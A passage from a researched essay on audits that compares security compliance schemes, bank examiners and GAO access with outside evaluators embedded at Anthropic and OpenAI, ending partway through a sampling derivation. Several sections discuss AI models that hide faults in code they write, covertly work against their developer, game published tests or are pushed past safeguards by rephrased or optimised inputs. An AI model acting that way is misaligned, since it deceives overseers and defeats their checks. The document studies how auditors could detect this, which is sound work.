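ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard, also leaves many decisions to the company. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the way a company identifies security risks, chooses controls, checks them and corrects mistakes. The current version lists 93 possible controls in an annex, and a company must justify any it leaves out. A company that passes the audit gets a short certificate, whereas a SOC 2 audit produces a long report that includes the individual tests.

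The card companies' standard, PCI DSS, gives businesses less discretion. Any business that handles payment cards must revoke people's access immediately when they leave and disable accounts that nobody has used for 90 days. FedRAMP, the scheme for cloud services that US federal agencies use, takes its controls from a government catalogue and sets many of the deadlines that the catalogue leaves open. Under its traditional requirements, a provider has only hours to revoke access when someone leaves. CMMC, the Defense Department's scheme for contractors, has three levels, and the middle one contains 110 requirements.

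| Scheme | Who uses it | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Service providers whose customers ask for it | An accounting firm | Usually every year |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Companies worldwide whose customers ask for it | A certification body | A full audit every three years, with smaller ones each year |
| PCI DSS | Businesses that handle payment cards | An approved assessor for the largest; most others assess themselves | Every year, often with quarterly scans for weaknesses |
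| FedRAMP | Cloud providers that sell to US federal agencies | An independent assessor, after which a federal official decides whether to accept the risk | Every year, with monthly reports under the traditional process |
| CMMC | US defence contractors | The contractor, an outside assessor or the Defense Department, depending on the level | Every one to three years, with a yearly statement of compliance |

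A fixed deadline is easy to check and makes companies comparable. But it may be wrong for many of them, and a company can meet the 90-day rule while leaving a dangerous account open for 89 days. With a flexible criterion, customers have to read what the company promised. For this reason, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, objects to calling SOC 2 a certification. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, she points out that two examinations may cover quite different things. She also says that SOC 2 offers the same level of assurance as an audit of accounts. The level of assurance describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how strict the company's controls are.

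### Breaches at compliant companies

In September 2013 an assessor certified that the American retailer Target complied with PCI DSS. Two months later, intruders broke into its network and went on to steal the details of about 40 million payment cards. According to *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by staff of the US Senate's commerce committee, the intruders had stolen a heating contractor's login, and Target appeared to have ignored several automatic warnings. An assessor can confirm that a company has alarms and a procedure for answering them, but not that staff will follow the procedure after the assessment.

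A more recent case involves LiteLLM, whose software gives developers a single connection to more than 100 AI models. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of its software package, designed to steal passwords and cloud credentials from anyone who installed them. TechInformed reports that the attackers got in through a compromised scanner that LiteLLM used to find security weaknesses in its own code. LiteLLM said that release credentials stored in a shared environment had made the damage worse. The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and the company's cloud service was not affected. An examination of a cloud service need not cover the process for releasing a free software package, so it is worth checking a report's scope.

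Such cases show that certified companies can suffer breaches, but not whether certification makes breaches rarer. Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* said that none of the breached companies Verizon had investigated in ten years had fully complied with PCI DSS at the time of the breach. It also found that under a third of companies still fully complied less than a year after passing an assessment. If compliance made no difference, roughly the same share of the breached companies should have complied. That none did is some evidence that the controls help, although investigators look harder after a breach than assessors do on a routine visit, and they know where to look.

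The British government reported in 2024 that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, made 92% fewer insurance claims than those without it. The certificate may not explain the whole difference, because careful companies are more likely to seek one. A government could better measure the certificate's effect by offering free certification to a random half of the small firms that apply and comparing their breaches with the other half's.

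### Reports that all look alike

TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM's certificates had been handled by Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve of faking much of the process. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, analysed a leak that included 494 draft SOC 2 reports, of which all but one or two contained the same clumsy sentences. The 259 Type II drafts also gave identical test results. According to each one, the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left.

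One such statement is unremarkable, as minware's report shows, but 259 are hard to believe. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers for the three months, the chance that 259 separate companies would all do so is about 7% (0.99^259). If each had a 95% chance, the figure would be less than one in 500,000. Some of the drafts were evidently trial runs, so the number of real companies was somewhat smaller.

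*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026) reports that Delve's founders deny the accusations and call them a "coordinated smear campaign". The company says that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, and it has offered customers free re-audits. Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (May 2026) still described the claims as allegations. The drafts are strong evidence that someone filled in the auditors' conclusions from a template, but weaker evidence about what the auditors did next. However, DeepDelver compared some drafts with the finished reports and found that only the signature had changed.

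Accountants had complained about careless reports before the leak became public. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes software vendors that promise results within weeks or even hours and pass clients to small audit firms, which sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said any five reports from such a firm would differ only in the client's logo. The critics quoted there have a stake in this, because they compete with these firms and charge more. But the AICPA took the complaint seriously enough to change how it checks members' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers who suspect a problem should compare about five of a firm's SOC 2 files. If the firm used the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for every client, its work probably breaks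 professional standards.

Low prices make the problem worse. DeepDelver recounts that Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then agreed to provide SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test for $6,000. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid for the testing at $30 an hour.

### Checking controls and trying to break in

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can lose their value without anyone faking anything. Auditors cannot watch everything a large organisation does, so they examine its systems for controlling the work. The organisation learns which records auditors want and gets better at producing them. The auditors grow more comfortable, but nobody finds out whether the work has improved. After a scandal, the usual response is to demand more audits of the same kind.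 Power drew mostly on British examples and did not measure how often this happens, but his description fits much of security compliance. The payroll company could close every ticket for a departing employee on time and still not notice that a former engineer's password works on a server missing from its records.

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu extended the worry to AI in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). Their term "audit-washing" means using a weak or poorly defined audit to make a technology look acceptable. Such an audit can be worse than none, because customers and regulators may stop asking questions. They argue that it should be clear who conducts an audit, what it covers, why it is conducted, and which standards it uses.

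In a penetration test, a company hires experts to break into its systems under agreed rules. The testers can look beyond the company's list of controls, so they might find a forgotten server and try old passwords on it. A successful break-in is hard to dispute. A failed attempt proves less, because the testers may have had only two weeks and a list of systems to leave alone, restrictions a real intruder doesn't face. Penetration testers also learn little about how consistently the company follows its routines. Even if they find no accounts that should have been closed, the IT team may still forget to close one next month.

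Each method makes up for weaknesses in the other, and several schemes already combine them. PCI DSS requires many businesses to maintain the listed controls and commission a penetration test every year. CDCK uses a "bug bounty" platform, through which outsiders report weaknesses. The best reply to Power is that standardised evidence need not replace judgement. If software collects the account records, the auditor has more time to ask which servers are missing from them. Pawlicki welcomes software used in this way and objects only when it determines the result. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audits of AI developers to follow a standard process in which auditors can still choose their methods, set their own measures, and widen the scope when they find something odd.

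This would work if someone paid for an expert's judgement. A company that needs a report only to complete a sale has little reason to pay for more of an expert's time, especially if its customer will not read the report. Combined audits are therefore more likely to last where the report's reader, such as an insurer or a card company, bears some of the loss from a bad audit.

### What the AI standards measure

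ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, does for AI what ISO 27001 does for security. An organisation must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and their effects on people, and review whether its controls work. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these organisations, including the competence of their auditors. Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, a system that can take actions by itself, to handle refunds. An ISO 42001 audit could establish that the retailer assessed the agent's risks before launch and put someone in charge of it, but not how often the agent wrongly grants refunds.

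AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer to addressing that question. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA and this company announced a joint offering, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, and testers retest the agents every quarter, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). For the refund agent, the SOC 2 examination might cover who can change its settings, while the technical tests might include attempts to prompt it into issuing an improper refund. The offering suits a business deciding whether to rely on an agent, but assessing how a frontier developer trains and guards its models would require a different examination.

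For those developers, the nearest thing to a compliance audit is a review against their own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks they test for and which safeguards they apply at given levels of capability. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that an independent reviewer assess whether a company follows its framework. Such reviews could increase compliance and reassure outsiders, but they cost money, expose secrets to more people and could embarrass the company. The paper describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of these reviews.

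A developer's framework might bar the company from releasing a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons until certain safeguards are in place. A reviewer could ask for the test results, check that staff tested the version the company released, and check that the safeguards were in place before the launch. If the rule requires only "appropriate safeguards", the reviewer has little to check. A company could also comply fully with a framework that omits an important danger. In SOC 2, companies write their own controls but the AICPA writes the criteria, so an auditor can reject a control that is too weak to meet them. A reviewer who uses only the developer's framework has no such outside standard, unlike the auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose.

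Governments have not yet filled this gap. The White House accord of September 2026, which leading AI companies signed, calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess developers' safety controls. But Desai, who runs Schellman, pointed out in November that it did not define who is qualified to do so or what independence requires. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

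### Why "safe" is harder to define than "secure"

An auditor can look at a system and see whether a former employee's account is still open. Many questions about AI cannot be checked this directly until people agree on a definition. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) list fairness, transparency and safety among the things an AI audit might try to establish, and note that the parties first need a shared definition of fairness.

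An auditor cannot test whether a hiring tool is fair until someone has chosen a definition of fairness, and that choice is a political and legal decision more than a technical one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, which 50 of the men and 30 of the women hold. A tool that advances exactly the licensed applicants makes no mistakes, but its selection rates are 50% and 30%. That gives an impact ratio of 0.6, well below the 0.8 rule of thumb that people apply to New York's bias audits. A tool that advanced 40 men and 40 women would have a ratio of 1, but it would have to reject ten licensed men and advance ten unlicensed women.

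Security specialists know from long experience that intruders use forgotten accounts, so it makes sense to require that these be closed. Less is known about which test results predict serious harm from an AI model. A model might refuse 99% of dangerous requests in a test and still help a determined user who rephrases one fifty times. A developer can also train a model to do well on a published test without making it safer in general. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and to check that tests measure what they are supposed to under realistic conditions. Keeping tests secret makes them harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the criteria.

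It is also harder to determine who is responsible for an AI system. Ema and colleagues observe that several organisations may develop and operate one system, using training data and software from others. The refund agent's owner may know nothing about how another company trained the model inside it. Security auditors have the same problem with cloud providers, which they exclude from the audit while stating the assumption, as Schellman did for CDCK. An AI auditor who excluded the model would omit the part that customers worry about most.

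Some parts of AI safety can be written as security controls. An auditor can check whether only approved staff can copy a model's weights, whether logs cover every internal use of a model, and whether the responsible manager signed the safety assessment before launch. A first set of criteria could start with these checks, as long as nobody treats good results as evidence of how the model behaves.

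### How long a result stays valid

Schellman signed its opinion on CDCK on 2 July 2026, about a month after the period it covered ended, and warned that the controls might become inadequate as conditions changed. A customer who reads the report the following spring relies on information nearly a year old. Annual audits rest on the assumption that a company's controls change slowly. Verizon's finding about lapsed PCI DSS compliance suggests that this assumption is doubtful even for ordinary computer security.

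AI systems can change much faster. Operators often retrain them after launch, so Ema and colleagues call for audits both before and during operation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that a finding lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

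Different findings would lapse at different times. Suppose an auditor examined a developer in January and reached four conclusions:

| Finding in January | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| The model refused 98% of test requests for help with computer intrusion | A change to the model, its instructions or its filters |
| Only 12 people could copy the model's weights | New staff permissions, or a move to another data centre |
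| Staff reviewed every safety alert within a day | A sharp rise in alerts, or cuts to the team |
| The safety team could delay a launch | A reorganisation, or a launch that went ahead over the team's objections |

If the developer updated the model in February, the auditor would need to repeat the refusal tests but could probably keep the rest. Brundage and colleagues suggest choosing audit methods according to how quickly the thing being audited changes. Auditors would periodically examine governance and safety culture in depth, add reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and use automated checks for things that change quickly, such as a model's responses and settings.

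Retesting only on a fixed timetable can leave most versions of a system untested. If a company changes its refund agent every two weeks, a quarterly retest covers about one version in six. Reviews after major changes would help, but the company may be tempted to call a large change minor. An auditor could reduce that temptation by agreeing with the company in advance that any retraining counts as major, and by running a short automatic test on every version. The auditor would then do a full retest if the results changed by more than a set amount.

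Automatic tests repeat similar questions, so a developer may learn to satisfy them. They can also miss dangers that nobody thought of when writing them. Human experts would still need to try periodically to make the system fail, as they do in computer security. Customers would also need a way to learn that a finding had lapsed. A SOC 2 report is usually a document in a customer's files, where it looks just as valid after a major change to the system as before. A public register showing which version of a system each finding covers, and whether the finding still stands, would serve customers better.

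## Getting access to evidence: government auditors, bank examiners and AI evaluators

The payroll company's auditor could test 15 closed accounts only because the company supplied a list of everyone who had left. Without such a list, an auditor sees only what the auditee chooses to show. Auditors get access on three main legal bases. A statute can give them the right to demand records, a regulator can use its supervisory powers to place them inside an institution for years, or the auditee can let them in under a contract. Outside evaluators of frontier AI mostly depend on contracts, although Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision.

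### The GAO's right to records

Federal law requires agencies to give the Government Accountability Office (GAO) the information it asks for about their duties, activities and finances, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. The GAO must protect a record as strictly as the agency that supplied it, and GAO staff face the same penalties as agency staff for leaking it. An agency therefore usually cannot refuse a request just because a file is confidential.

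If an agency refuses access, the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, sends a written request to the head of the agency. The agency head then has 20 days to say what the agency is withholding and why. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to Congress, the President and the Attorney General, and can sue 20 days after that. The law makes exceptions for some intelligence activities. It also lets the President or the White House budget director block a lawsuit by certifying that disclosing certain internal deliberations or law-enforcement records would substantially impair the government's work.

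The GAO's power to sue for records is limited in practice. In *Walker v. Cheney* (2002), Comptroller General David Walker, the head of the GAO, sued for records of whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met and what it had cost. A federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the GAO was entitled to the records. He held that Walker had suffered no personal injury that would let him sue, and noted that neither chamber of Congress nor any committee had authorised the suit or issued its own subpoena. The GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress confirmed by statute that the GAO may go to court for records, but the judge's objection was constitutional, so the statute may not have removed it. Most agencies cooperate anyway because the GAO reports to Congress, which funds them.

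The GAO has much less access to private companies. It can subpoena a company's records only if a law or an agreement already gives it access to them, which usually means that federal money is involved. Even then its access may be narrow. Merck's contracts to sell drugs to the government gave the GAO access to related records, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983) that these included the cost of making the drugs and generally not Merck's spending on research and marketing. If an agency bought a chatbot on similar terms, the GAO could find out how the agency used it but would probably have no right to see how the developer had trained it.

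### Resident bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, places resident examiners in the largest ones. By law, they may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. On an ordinary day, an examiner might read the latest report on trading losses and risk limits, ask the bank's internal auditors about an overdue fix, check a few loan files, and read the minutes of last week's risk committee meeting. An examiner who reads the same report every month may also notice when a figure disappears from it.

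Banks tolerate this access partly because little of what examiners see becomes public. Examination reports belong to the regulator, and a bank may not publish its own rating. An examiner who reveals borrowers' names without permission can go to prison. A bank can show examiners confidential advice from its lawyers without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. The public almost never reads the findings, so it has to trust that somebody competent has examined the bank. AI evaluators have so far had less access than bank examiners but have published more of their findings.

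Examiners who spend years inside one bank can also come to share its outlook. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to review its supervision. In his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), Beim described staff who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up, and quoted one who had seen the "capture set in" within three weeks. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later released secret recordings of colleagues softening their criticism of the bank. The New York Fed had dismissed her in 2012 and denied that her findings were the reason.

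These accounts come from one institution and do not show how common the problem is. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) offer broader evidence that a bank's rating depends on who examines it. They studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. The federal supervisors were about twice as likely to downgrade a bank. State supervisors' concern for the local economy seemed to explain part of the gap, so examiners can become lenient even without personal ties to a bank's staff.

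Regulators can rotate their examiners and have a team from outside the bank review the examiners' judgements. But an examiner who stays independent can still overlook a problem. Dozens of federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion. A US Senate subcommittee found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the OCC had failed to investigate repeated breaches of the Chief Investment Office's risk limits and had tolerated reports that left out that office's performance figures.

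### When access depends on a contract

An American company and its accounting firm agree on the firm's access in an engagement letter, which is much like an AI evaluator's contract. But the accountants have more leverage than an AI evaluator. If management withholds important records, they can decline to give an opinion, and the SEC does not accept a listed company's annual accounts without one. British law goes further by entitling a company's auditor to see the accounting records at any time and making it a crime for an officer to knowingly or recklessly mislead the auditor.

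An AI evaluator can also withdraw from an evaluation and say why. This may embarrass the developer but does not stop it from selling its model.

### What an AI evaluator might need to see

If an evaluator suspects that a model sometimes hides faults in the code it writes for its developer, each kind of access would help the evaluator answer a different part of the question.

| Access | What it could show |
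|---|---|
| Questions and answers | How often the model leaves faults in tasks that the evaluator sets |
| Its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering | Whether it wrote about planning a fault |
| Its weights and internal activity | Whether it treats tests differently from real work, and whether a little more training brings the behaviour out |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded code that merely passed the automatic checks |
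| Logs of internal use | Whether it has already hidden faults in the company's own software |
| Staff interviews | Whether an engineer noticed the problem, and which repairs failed |
| Board minutes | What the directors knew when they approved the launch |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which lets them choose inputs and see outputs. With only that access, they have to guess how the model would respond to inputs they haven't tried, and can seldom tell what caused a failure. With "white-box" access to the weights, auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for an input that defeats a safeguard. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. The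 paper adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the company's own test results, which can help auditors trace a fault to its source.

The argument for white-box access is strongest for failures that are rare or that a model conceals. If the public can reach a model only through a chat window, an auditor with the same access can try much of what an ordinary attacker would try, but will learn less about what a thief could do with stolen weights. White-box access lets an auditor run better experiments, but it does not guarantee an explanation, because methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are still imperfect.

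Evaluators' access has widened since then. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees for a review of the company's sabotage report. Early in 2026, developers who took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and information on how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and did not wait for a product launch. The companies still decided which non-public information METR could include in the public report.

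### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and cited supervisors embedded in banks as a precedent. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had begun to receive this access. The company's other evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

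The METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article that quotes the announcement. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up any veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

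METR's assessment of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, already under way at the time, shows how much redaction can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for more than eleven weeks, from August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and test scores. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

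METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

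The blogger SE Gyges objected to the bank comparison before these terms came out. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The October terms resolve some of the doubts about publication, but they do not resolve the last objection, which weakens the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

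### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. The programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, is narrower. It gives each of four organisations a defined task:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is assessing whether models might covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice. Six staff will work there for four months.
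- METR is examining misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also plans for METR to test its monitoring systems again.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, is analysing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

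Goodfire's work is useful but close to a first-party audit, since OpenAI is its main reader. Mowshowitz similarly compares it to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

The assessors can receive material that is not available through a chat window. OpenAI lists source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with researchers, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). METR may set its own priorities within the one training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to "a handful" of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report what OpenAI approved or refused. The announcement says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

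The restrictions on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. Apollo Research may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An engineer worried about a manager's decision may still keep quiet if the company has to know about the conversation first.

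Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it may report a refusal to confirm and explain how this limits its conclusions. Financial auditors also rely on formal confirmation, and require management to sign a letter about the accuracy of what it has told them. But if a warehouse clerk tells an auditor that half the stock is missing, the auditor can take this into account in the audit opinion without the company's permission.

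OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It may also ask Apollo to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Transluce has the further restriction that it cannot publish results about models used only by OpenAI's staff, even though some of the most serious risks may arise during that internal use.

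| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who can redact or delay findings | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO audit of an agency | The GAO, usually at the request of Congress | The GAO, within secrecy laws; the agency comments on a draft | Congress, by changing the law |
| Resident bank examination | The regulator | The regulator, which seldom publishes findings | The regulator or Congress |
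| METR at Anthropic | METR, within the access that Anthropic gives | Anthropic, in narrow categories and without a veto | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Both, by agreement | OpenAI, for confidential information | The pilot lasts four months; OpenAI would have to agree to more |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Both, with OpenAI deciding on extra access | OpenAI, for non-public information; nothing on internal-only models | The pilot lasts six weeks; both intend a larger one in early 2027 |

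Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so at least some people outside management will see the evidence that was removed. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, whereas a bank examiner's unredacted report goes to a government agency that can give the bank orders.

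### How strong is the case for secrecy?

Anthropic justifies its arrangement much as Brundage, Avin and colleagues justified their 2020 proposal, by arguing that evaluators can examine information that would be harmful to publish, then report their conclusions. For example, an intruder could use details of a company's security, and a criminal could learn from a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

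Accountants and examiners routinely handle comparable secrets. An accounting firm may know about a merger weeks before investors do, and the largest firms audit direct competitors. Bank examiners have information that could start a run on a bank, and some GAO staff read classified files. These professions show that outsiders can see sensitive material without publishing it. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to leave details out of a report than to withhold them from the auditor.

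AI developers face some unusual risks. A competitor would struggle to profit from a stolen loan file, but someone who reads one sentence about a better training method could remember it and use it at a rival company. If someone copies a model's weights, the developer cannot get them back. An evaluator who works for several developers is also an attractive target for spies. But large banks have similar worries about their customers' data, and they respond by controlling how examiners see it.

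METR (2026) describes several such controls. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can query it or read its answers. The researchers keep a separate copy of the analysis code for each evaluation. Staff log in with physical security keys, mostly from approved devices. New recruits practise answering awkward questions, because even a denial can reveal information. If a researcher says that METR has no access to one company's new model but stays silent about another's, the silence may imply that METR has access to the second.

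METR also tells staff to avoid sweeping comparisons between developers outside official statements. A researcher may compare two companies' published results but should not say informally that no company has a model close to a certain level of ability. The rule protects secrets, but it also makes the people who have seen the most unreleased models less free to join public debates about them.

For more sensitive material, an evaluator can work in a secure room. American courts use this method in patent cases. The expert reads the other side's source code on a computer with no internet connection, cannot copy it, and may print only a limited number of pages. OpenAI similarly provides devices and a secure workspace on its premises. A secure room protects files well, but the company can see when the auditor comes and perhaps which files the auditor opens. Long visits also take up a small team's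 time.

Casper and colleagues suggest another method, a testing interface between the auditor and the weights. The auditor sends a program to the developer's computers, which run it on the model and return only the permitted results. The auditor might measure the model's internal activity on 10,000 prompts without being able to copy the weights. This works well for tests the interface's designers expected. If a strange result calls for a measurement the interface doesn't support, someone at the company may have to add it, and the auditor would then have to explain what the audit team is looking for.

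The auditor also needs to keep the test questions secret, so the interface would have to hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor, perhaps by running on computers that an independent third party operates. Auditing most financial records doesn't require this secrecy, because a company can't pass a stock count without the stock, even if it knows the count is coming.

### Where the comparison with examiners breaks down

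Governments could give AI auditors firmer access. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to a model through an interface or to its source code, and can fine a company that refuses. A national law could also copy the British rule on company auditors and give an accredited AI auditor a direct right to records and explanations. METR and Apollo Research have no such right of their own at the companies they assess, and a company could let their contract expire after a critical report. Doing so would hurt the company's reputation. That risk may be enough to protect access while public attention is high, but it is a poor basis for an audit that has to continue for decades.

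Even with a legal right to every file, AI evaluators might not be able to tell why a model behaves as it does. Bank examiners rarely have this problem, because a loan file normally contains the reasons for the loan and they can ask the banker who approved it. A model's weights contain no such explanation, and the engineers who trained the model may not have one either. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and METR found that the company's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. To answer questions that the company itself cannot, evaluators will also need computing power and time to run their own experiments.

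## How much testing is enough: materiality, sampling and levels of assurance

Even with access to every record, an auditor has time to examine only some. A large company may record millions of transactions a year, and its accounting firm checks a small fraction of them before giving an opinion on the whole. The firm decides how large an error must be to matter, estimates how likely such an error is, and tests until the chance of missing one is acceptably small. Someone auditing an AI system would need an equivalent of each step.

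### How large an error matters

An error in a company's accounts is material if knowing about it would probably change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of the year's profit before tax. If a company reports a pre-tax profit of $20 million, its auditor might set materiality at $1 million. Small errors can add up, so the auditor would plan the tests around a lower figure, perhaps $700,000.

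Some errors matter even when they are small. In a 1999 bulletin, the SEC warned companies and auditors against relying on the 5% rule alone. An error of $100,000 can be material if it turns a small loss into a profit, hides an illegal payment or earns the managers a bonus.

The auditor alone sets the materiality threshold. British auditors of listed companies also publish it, so investors can see how large an error the audit was designed to catch.

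### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts containing a material error. Textbooks split it into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to stop or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. The auditor can only estimate inherent risk and control risk, but can lower detection risk by testing more.

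Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%, assumes the worst about inherent risk (100%), and puts control risk at 50% after testing the controls. Then

0.05 = 1 × 0.5 × detection risk,

so detection risk may be at most 10%. The auditor's tests must have at least a 90% chance of catching a material error.

The 5% is a share of all audits, so the chance that a clean opinion is wrong is higher. Out of 100 companies like this one, 50 would have materially wrong accounts, and the auditor would miss the error in five of them. If the auditor also approved all 50 sets of correct accounts, five of the 55 approved sets would be wrong, so an investor who reads a clean opinion faces about a 9% chance that the accounts are materially wrong.

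Auditors mostly rate these risks as high, medium or low because nobody can measure them precisely. Multiplying them also assumes they are independent, even though a dishonest finance director can both create an error and disable the control that should have caught it.

In this model, an AI developer's safeguards would serve as the internal controls, and an auditor who trusted them could do fewer tests. But that trust can be misplaced. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content. An auditor who relied on the classifier during those months would have tested too little.

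### How many clean results are enough

If 5% of a company's invoices contain an error, a randomly chosen invoice has a 95% chance of being clean, and *n* of them have a chance of 0.95^*n* of all being clean. For any error rate *q*, the chance is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To rule out an error rate of *q* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

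Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*).

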